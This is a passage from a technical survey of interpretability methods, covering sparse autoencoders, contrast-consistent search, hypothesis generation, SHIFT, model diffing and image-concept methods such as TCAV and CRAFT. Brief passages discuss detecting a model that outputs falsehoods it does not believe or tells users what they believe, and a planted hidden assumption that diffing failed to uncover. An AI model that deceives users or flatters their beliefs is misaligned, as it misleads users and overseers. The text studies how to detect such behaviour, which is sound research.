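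More data makes features more consistent between dictionaries, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference, but only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched it. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that there was enough data to determine which features the dictionary contains. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

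Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Autoencoders trained on it had hardly any stable latents, yet language models could still write high-scoring descriptions of the latents. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, while description scores did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

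### Two proposals from October 2026

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed stock of features, using at most $K$ at a time. They prove that if the inputs cover every combination of features richly enough, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones.

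This implies that features in a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and typically 1 per cent.

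The results are hard to explain if the features are arbitrary. But autoencoders of the same type share a training method, which could favour certain directions, and a comparison with principal components doesn't rule this out. Running the same tests on an embedding model with random weights would be a stronger control. The results also supported a third prediction, that large enough dictionaries recover both broad features and their subdivisions, but the team used labels to choose the latents and their thresholds for that test.

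Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, try to make dictionaries more consistent across training runs. They suspect that runs learn different dictionaries because the encoder estimates each sparse code poorly, so they drop the encoder and solve a small optimisation problem for every activation. Matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across two vision and two language models. That is 17.6 per cent above the average of six other methods but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. The method improved more on how consistently the directions were active, beating the best alternative by 13.3 per cent. The largest models they tested were small by current standards, and the method takes more compute to train.

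Consistency is also easy to get for the wrong reason, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the same directions would be perfectly consistent. A milder form of this problem may have affected published work. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that every autoencoder in that collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features between layers. Choi and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't establish that the features are true, although the two were closely related in their tests on synthetic features.

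### A label-free search for truth

Contrast-consistent search replaces labels with logic instead of sparsity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to know what a language model takes to be true even when its output is false. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves, and trained a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answer is right. If these probabilities are $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", the loss for one question is

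$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The loss is calculated without the correct answers. Its first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and its second penalises the probe for giving probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method's accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for reading the answer from the models' outputs and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's output accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the method's accuracy did not fall. Swapping true and false doesn't change the method's loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result. This uses one bit of label information per test, and they described a way to avoid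 it.

The larger problem is that other properties share this logical structure with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 for every question that mentions a dog, and the reverse for all others, both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent such a property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

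In one experiment, the model Chinchilla-70B had to judge whether film reviews were positive. With ordinary prompts, the label-free methods did well. The team then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many runs of contrast-consistent search separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Simpler techniques that look for the largest differences between activations behaved similarly, which suggests that the logical conditions in contrast-consistent search contributed little to the results.

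Contrast-consistent search therefore depends on an assumption that isn't in its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes it as knowledge being the second most prominent difference within the pairs, after the difference between "Yes" and "No". Something close to this seems to hold on ordinary film reviews. It fails when a prompt contains somebody's opinion, which is where one would want to separate what a model knows from what it has read.

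### What "label-free" can mean

A label gives information about one concept, but an assumption such as sparsity applies to every feature at once, so an autoencoder can use it to learn features that nobody has named. For the same reason, training looks the same whether or not the assumption holds for a particular latent, which makes a failure easy to miss. Researchers can fairly call a method "label-free" if they used no labels in training or selection and state what they assumed instead.

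We can then test the assumption. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent that seems to stand for dogs. We could retrain the autoencoder with other seeds, texts and sizes, and check whether a latent with nearly the same direction appears each time. It should not appear when we train on a copy of the model with random weights. We could also add an irrelevant but conspicuous word to half the texts, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and see whether the latent starts to follow that word. None of these tests requires concept labels. A latent that passed them would be unlikely to be an accident of one run, but every run might still share a bias, such as a tendency to learn common topics first. To rule that out, we would need some features whose true identity we already know.

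## Finding concepts nobody has named

If nobody suspects that dogs matter to a question, nobody will label texts about dogs or build a probe for them. Building detectors for thousands of concepts in advance, as Wu and colleagues did, helps only if the right concept is among them. So sparse autoencoders may be useful for finding concepts nobody has named, which AxBench can't measure because every task in it starts with a named concept.

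### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues base their position paper, first released in 2025 and revised for a 2026 conference, on the distinction between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is an output. In detection and steering, the investigator specifies a concept, such as dogs, and the method detects it or steers the model towards it. Unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, also takes the concept as an input. In other tasks the concept is the output, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders have done badly where the concept is an input and well where it is an output.

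Autoencoders may do worse than probes at classification because a reconstructed activation contains less information than the original, which puts a classifier that reads latents at a disadvantage to one that reads raw activations. They may do worse than prompts at steering because developers train language models to follow prompts. But autoencoders are much better suited than probes or steering prompts to listing candidate answers to an open question.

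"Unknown" here means only that the investigator could not have said beforehand that surprise was the answer to the question about clicks. The investigator may know the concept of surprise well, and the language model may represent it too. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also says that autoencoders are better at discovering concepts than at detecting them, but it cites the position paper for this.

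### From headlines to hypotheses

The main evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets contains pairs of headlines for the same article. The website Upworthy had shown each visitor one of the two at random, so the data reveal which headline drew more clicks. The method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a small autoencoder, with around a thousand latents, learns to rebuild these vectors. This step ignores the clicks.
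2. A regression predicts clicks from the latents' activity. It includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain.
3. For each remaining latent, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the latent's activity on 200 texts.

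Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines get more clicks if they refer to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. To test it, GPT-4o-mini reads headlines that weren't used in the three steps and marks the ones that fit the description. A second regression then tests whether these marks predict clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so a latent that misses half of all headlines about surprise can still lead to a correct hypothesis. The same fault would directly lower a detector's score.

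Movva and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for selecting latents before describing them. Let $Y$ be 1 if a headline wins its pair and 0 if it loses, and let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active. The latent's separation is the difference in win rate:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

If $\hat{Z}$ is 1 when the headline fits the description, then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(P[\hat{Z}=0],\ P[Z=0])}$$

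Precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active. Suppose both are 0.99, the latent and the description each apply to a tenth of headlines, and the latent's separation is 0.10. The right-hand side is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, so the description's separation is at least 0.089. But if precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.11, which is more than the latent's separation, so the description might not predict clicks at all.

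Real descriptions are closer to the second case. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.84, and 14 of the 15 successful headline hypotheses had separations of 0.16 or less. The inequality explains why accurate descriptions help, but it guarantees very little at these values, so the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from the test on new headlines.

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on headlines, restaurant reviews labelled with star ratings, and US Congress speeches labelled by party. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses directly from labelled examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and this table gives the number that were statistically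 significant when tested together on new texts.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Luck can't explain these counts, because the threshold was strict enough that 60 meaningless hypotheses would produce any significant results only about 15 per cent of the time. Testing the hypotheses together also prevents a method from getting credit more than once for the same idea in different words. Three researchers rated the 30 significant hypotheses from the headlines and speeches, and by majority vote found 24 helpful and 29 interpretable.

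HypotheSAEs leads by much less in prediction than in the number of findings. Its 20 hypotheses about headlines together predicted the winner with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam's. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better than those of HypotheSAEs. One HypoGeniC hypothesis, that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", predicts a low rating well but almost restates it. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

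### Outcome labels and concept labels

One of the headlines that strongly activated the surprise latent begins "They Went To Rescue A Hurt Little Dog Hiding In A Bush". If it beat the alternative headline, that result would be an outcome label, which doesn't show whether readers clicked because of the dog, the rescue, the surprise promised in the headline's next sentence or something else. A concept label would mark the headline as mentioning surprise, but someone has to think of surprise before they can assign it.

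HypotheSAEs proposes concepts using thousands of outcome labels and no concept labels. GPT-4o-mini then labels new headlines for the proposed concept, but these labels are used only to test the hypothesis. Once surprise is a known concept, a prompt or a probe may well be a better way to detect it in headlines.

The method is still partly supervised, and its score for predicting clicks is an ordinary supervised-learning result. Movva and colleagues tested what the unlabelled step adds by leaving it out. In one version they selected entries of the raw embedding, and in another they trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to predict the outcome and described those neurons. The best of these versions produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 for the full method. All the versions used the same outcome labels, so labels alone can't explain why the autoencoder did better. Its latents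 were also easier to describe, with an average F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative.

Developers train chatbots on preference data, which raise a similar question about why people prefer one response to another. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained small autoencoders on the differences between pairs of responses and used people's choices only in the last step. In votes from Chat Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Refusal is a familiar concept, but a developer might not have suspected that voters penalised it so heavily, often choosing toxic answers instead.

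The same study tested whether the latents reflect people's reasons. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the four latents active on the corresponding pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive latents.

These findings are about readers and voters, and the embedding model is only a tool for reaching them. The hypothesis about surprise would be just as good if nobody understood how that model works. So a method can succeed at discovery, as it can at detection, without showing that we understand the model.

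Peng and colleagues' other main example does concern a model's workings. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it wrote a rhyming second line. Using a close relative of sparse autoencoders, they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe for rabbits would have been easy to build, but researchers had little reason to build one before seeing that feature.

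### A known concept with no data to isolate it

Finding unnamed concepts may matter less if the most important problems involve concepts we can already name. Someone who monitors a chatbot for harmful requests already knows what to look for, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who mainly care about such problems have less reason to work on autoencoders. Marks guesses that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He places most of the value in cases where the investigator can name the concept but has no data that separates it from something else.

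Suppose we want to classify biographies by profession, but every nurse in our training set is a woman and every professor is a man. We know gender could mislead the classifier, but each profession label is also a gender label. If activations have one entry for gender and one for profession, the nurses are at (1, 1) and the professors at (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). A male nurse at (0, 1) and a female professor at (1, 0) both score 1 along this direction. More biographies of the same kind won't help, because the gender direction (1, 0) separates the nurses from the professors just as well as the profession direction (0, 1).

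Marks and his co-authors designed SHIFT for this situation, and it works without gender labels or biographies of male nurses. It uses a dictionary learned from other text, in which gender and profession vary separately. The researchers first train the profession classifier and find the latents that most affect its decisions. A person then reads texts that activate each latent and identifies the latents that respond to gender, such as one for "she" and "her". Switching those latents off removes most of gender's influence on the classifier, ideally leaving it with the direction (0, 1).

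SHIFT still uses some supervision, since sorting 50 latents into "gender" and "not gender" takes 50 human judgements. But these judgements depend on understanding what the latents respond to, so SHIFT counts as interpretability by Marks's criterion.

A simpler solution is to delete words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies. This requires knowing that gender is the problem, but it doesn't require gender labels or an autoencoder, and Marks reports that it also does well. He concludes that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones, but he still thinks interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost nothing else can.

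Marks's example of a harder problem is distinguishing a model that gives the answer it represents as correct from one that gives the answer it predicts the user believes. No list of words separates the two. One reader asked whether such problems would arise, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead. That seems right for classifying biographies of nurses and professors. For the harder problem, the data would have to include questions on which the investigators know the user is wrong, and these would be difficult to find on subjects where the model has more information than the investigators. But nobody has yet shown that SHIFT works on this problem, and its results on the biographies are weak evidence that it would.

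### Language models as rival discoverers

A language model can also read two sets of texts and describe how they differ, so claims that autoencoders are good at discovery need a comparison with this baseline, just as claims about detection needed a comparison with the difference in means. HypoGeniC was one such baseline, but it generated hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the one that described the autoencoder's latents.

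Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared different chatbots' answers to the same prompts. They had one language model read all the answers and counted how often each latent of its autoencoder was active on each chatbot's answers. The outcome label is which chatbot wrote the answer. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. The differences they found were larger on average than those that language models proposed on their own, and cost between a half and an eighth as much to find.

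*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) objects to the measure behind this result, the difference in how often a judge sees a behaviour in each model's answers. The measure mixes how common a behaviour is with how well it distinguishes the models. A behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of answer pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.10, and so does one that occurs in every pair and points to the right model 55 per cent of the time.

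They scored the two aspects separately and improved the language-model baseline, which then did about as well as the autoencoder method in three comparisons. But the two methods produced different kinds of hypotheses. When a new version of Gemini began using more tables, the language-model method described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder method described pipe and hyphen characters. In another comparison, one model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496, and only the language-model method detected the difference.

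In the most informative of the three comparisons, both methods failed to discover that developers had trained a model to assume its user was female. Both methods read the model's answers to 1,000 prompts, not the trained model's own activations. The assumption hardly ever showed in those answers, so no method that reads only the answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

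Autoencoders seem to have a clearer advantage when the pattern is rare. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder method recovered the correlations, whereas a language model found them only for some orderings of the texts. In the training data for a model called Tulu-3, their method also found a link between certain mathematics prompts and responses containing "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this link. The team then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase in this way, and sometimes used it in answers to programming questions too.

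Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, made two collections of US Congress bill summaries and planted known differences in subtopic between them. Among health bills, for instance, one collection might cover mental health and the other the drug industry. A judge scored each proposed difference 1 if it matched a planted one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was unrelated.

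| Method | Target topics equally common in both collections | Target topics rare in one collection | Differences reverse over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, given the context | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions of randomly grouped texts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder, plain selection | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Autoencoder, selection adjusted for context | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
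| Descriptions of correctly grouped texts | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The prompted model did badly, but in the two harder settings plain selection of latents did not do much better than describing random groups of texts. On a second measure, how well the hypotheses picked out the right texts, plain selection had no clear lead over random groups in those settings, and the prompted model slightly beat it in the easiest one. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that plain selection picks whatever best separates the two collections overall, which may be a side effect of something else. For instance, language about national parks predicts a politician's party partly because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

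The researcher specified which broad topics or periods the adjusted methods should compare within, and the methods used statistical corrections suited to each setting. Much of their success therefore comes from the researcher's knowledge of the context, although that knowledge doesn't include the answer. Just giving the language model the same context did not consistently improve its results.

### Plausible descriptions that fail a test

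A proposed concept can look right to experts and still be useless. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's play changed as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Their hypotheses came from single latents, groups of related latents, and a language model that summarised the games. Three developers of the training environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring, without knowing its source. A language model then tried to identify which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis.

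| Source of hypotheses | Share of ratings that were "helpful" | Hypotheses that significantly improved the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of latents | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single latents | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The developers liked the summaries best, but few of them helped. One of the most useful hypotheses, which came from a group of latents, improved accuracy by 47 percentage points. It was that the model increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. The test may understate how useful the summaries are, since they tend to describe long-term strategy and the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. But the counts for summaries and single latents may be too high, because none of the examples listed for either is significant on its own.

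Even so, the developers' approval did not reliably predict which source would pass the test. After a second user study, Yan and colleagues warned that hypotheses from both latents and language models may harm people's understanding even when they seem interesting and helpful. This makes Movva and colleagues' test on new headlines more persuasive than their helpfulness ratings. But such a test covers only the concepts a method proposes, not those it misses. The female-user assumption counted as a miss only because developers had planted it.

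## Concepts chosen by users and concepts found automatically in image models

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers who study image classifiers had to choose between testing named concepts and searching for unnamed ones. They first asked users for examples of a concept, then looked for ways to do without the examples. Their work includes a method that learns from labels and still yields findings about the model, as well as accurate models whose concepts are meaningless.

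### Testing a concept the user supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for answering questions such as whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The user collects pictures of striped things, which need not be zebras, and a set of random pictures. A linear probe then learns to separate the network's activations for the two groups at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

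The next step uses the network's own output. Let $h(a)$ be the score that the network gives to "zebra" when the activation at the chosen layer is $a$, and let $v$ be the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of a picture $x$ to stripes is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

A picture's sensitivity is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

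Suppose each activation has two entries, the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and we have five zebra pictures. The last two columns use a meaningless direction and its opposite.

| Gradient of the zebra score | Stripes (0.8, 0.6) | Meaningless (0.6, −0.8) | Its opposite (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.4 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
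| (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.2** |

The meaningless direction scores as high as the stripes direction, but its opposite is just as likely to be drawn at random, so meaningless directions score 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and used a t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had scored high for zebras, but the test ruled it out.

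Passing this test shows that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity, since 0.2 counts as much as 2.4.

### A supervised vector and an unsupervised answer

The vector for stripes is learned from concept labels, so the doubts about probes apply to it. But those labels record only which pictures are striped, not whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. That information comes from the gradient, which could have shown that the network doesn't use them. A supervised vector can therefore yield a finding about the model, as long as the finding is about the model's dependence on the concept and not how well the vector detects it.

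Kim and colleagues tested TCAV where they knew roughly what it should find. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. All four relied more on the image than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers the balance depended on how often the captions had been wrong. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps for two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

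In a medical test of TCAV, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For pictures of grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score. This was consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

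These findings depend on the concept vector, and a classifier's normal can be the wrong vector. Suppose the model in the dog example has an output that measures only formality, so its gradient is (0, 1.25) for every text. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, −0.6), which gives every text a sensitivity of −0.75 and a TCAV score of 0. Making a text more about dogs therefore seems to lower the output strongly, although it actually leaves the output unchanged. The difference in means points along (1, 0) and gives the correct sensitivity of zero. The TCAV score is still 0, rather than 0.5, because it counts only positive sensitivities.

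### How the answer varies with the examples

The random pictures also add noise to the concept activation vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text combinations agreed.

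In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew. They attribute this to pictures whose true sensitivity is close to zero, so that tiny changes in the vector keep flipping its sign. A user might get a score of 0.7 from one run and 0.5 from the next, and reach different conclusions about the same model. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs with a modest number of random pictures each. For users who need the vector itself, such as for steering, they recommend a difference in means with as many random examples as possible.

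Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split the examples among several runs. Each run then has fewer examples and a noisier vector, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They use all the examples for one vector and replace each picture's yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\text{vote}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard error of the sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of 0.5, sensitivities of 0.1 and −0.1 become votes of 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 1 and 0. A less steep version of the vote matches the average of many runs with no more variance, if the vector's sampling errors are normal with known covariance. This seems better when the covariance can be estimated well, and it also gives a concept with no effect a score of 0.5.

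Both proposals deal with chance in sampling, but neither helps if the user's pictures of the concept are unrepresentative. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which different picture collections gave quite different vectors for the same concept. Kim and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to their vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector evidently reflected suits, so pictures of chief executives in T-shirts might have given a different vector.

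### Finding concepts without examples

A user who tests stripes learns nothing about concepts that he or she didn't think of testing. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, made this objection to TCAV and proposed a method called ACE, which needs no examples of a concept. It takes pictures of one class (50 were enough in their tests) and works in three steps:

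1. Cut each picture into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment, run it through a network and cluster the resulting activations. Drop segments that fit their cluster poorly.
3. Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Cluster membership replaces the user's concept labels, so the third step can run as before. The class labels used to select the pictures are still supervision, but they are closer to outcome labels than to concept labels.

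ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Few users would have thought to collect pictures of jerseys, but 48 of the 50 training pictures of basketball that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey.

The team also tested whether the network relied on the concepts. Across 1,000 pictures, removing the five most important concepts made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of those it had got right. In another test, they pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages. So the segments influence the network's classifications, though a collage is unlike anything in its training data.

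ACE allows each segment only one concept. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced, removes this limit with non-negative matrix factorisation. It takes crops of pictures and stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept directions, and each row of $U$ shows how much of each concept a crop contains. If a concept is hard to understand, the user can split it into narrower concepts by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. CRAFT measures each concept's importance by varying the amounts in $U$ and calculating how much of the variation in the output that concept accounts for.

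It also selects pictures by the class the network predicts, not the correct class, so it can explain errors. One network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people shovelling snow.

### One equation for the automatic methods

These methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all learn a dictionary by minimising the same reconstruction error,

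$$\lVert A - U V^{\top} \rVert^2$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions. They differ only in what they require of $U$ and $V$. In a sparse autoencoder, a network computes $U$, and each row may have at most $K$ non-zero entries. The table gives the requirements of three other methods and their results on a ResNet-50 network, averaged over ten classes with 16,000 pictures each. The last column measures how much the directions change between different parts of the data.

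| Method | Requirement | Reconstruction error | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Clustering (ACE) | One concept per activation | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

No method is best on all three measures. Fel and colleagues favour non-negative factorisation as a compromise, partly because people find its concepts easier to interpret.

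These requirements affect whether each method can find the true directions in the dog example, which are (1, 0) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for formality. Principal component analysis can't return both, because they aren't at right angles. Clustering can't represent a formal text about dogs as a combination of the two. Non-negative factorisation allows both the true directions and the plain axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), since either pair can rebuild all six activations equally well without negative numbers. It doesn't favour either pair, whereas the sparsity penalty favoured the true one.

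### Labels from the model's own predictions

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary keeps the information the network uses. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took pictures that a network had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from a dictionary's concepts and passed them to the rest of the network. With CRAFT's concepts, the network still recognised only 40 per cent of the trains. The part of the activations that CRAFT discarded was small but important for the prediction.

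Their method, FACE, adds a term to the loss for non-negative factorisation:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(U W^{\top})\right)$$

Here $h$ gives the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. If the network gives "train" a probability of 0.9 on the original activation and 0.6 on the rebuilt one, with the rest going to "not train", the divergence is 0.23. With FACE's concepts, the network still recognised every train.

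Bhusal and colleagues compare FACE's training to supervised dictionary learning, with the network's predictions in place of class labels. No person supplies these labels, and they are the right ones to use because an explanation of the network should also cover its mistakes. But FACE was trained to agree with the predictions and CRAFT was not, so FACE's 100 per cent score mostly shows that its training worked.

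The predictions also give limited help in identifying individual concepts. Bhusal and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem and offer agreement with the predictions as the missing assumption. But both terms of the loss depend on $U$ and $W$ only through their product. The two pairs of directions for the dog texts rebuild the same activations, so they give the same predictions and the same loss. FACE can find which parts of the network's activations matter to its predictions, but that doesn't determine how to divide those parts into concepts.

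### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

To identify a bird's species, for example, a concept bottleneck model scores a picture for concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", then predicts the species from these scores alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a wrong score. The first such models needed pictures with concept labels. Later, post-hoc versions kept an existing network fixed and learned only a projection from its activations to concept scores and a final classifier that uses those scores. Their concept labels come from other picture collections or from models that connect images with text.

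Researchers often judge post-hoc concept bottleneck models by how well they predict the class. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this practice by replacing the concept directions with random ones and training only the final classifier. On four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Learned concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

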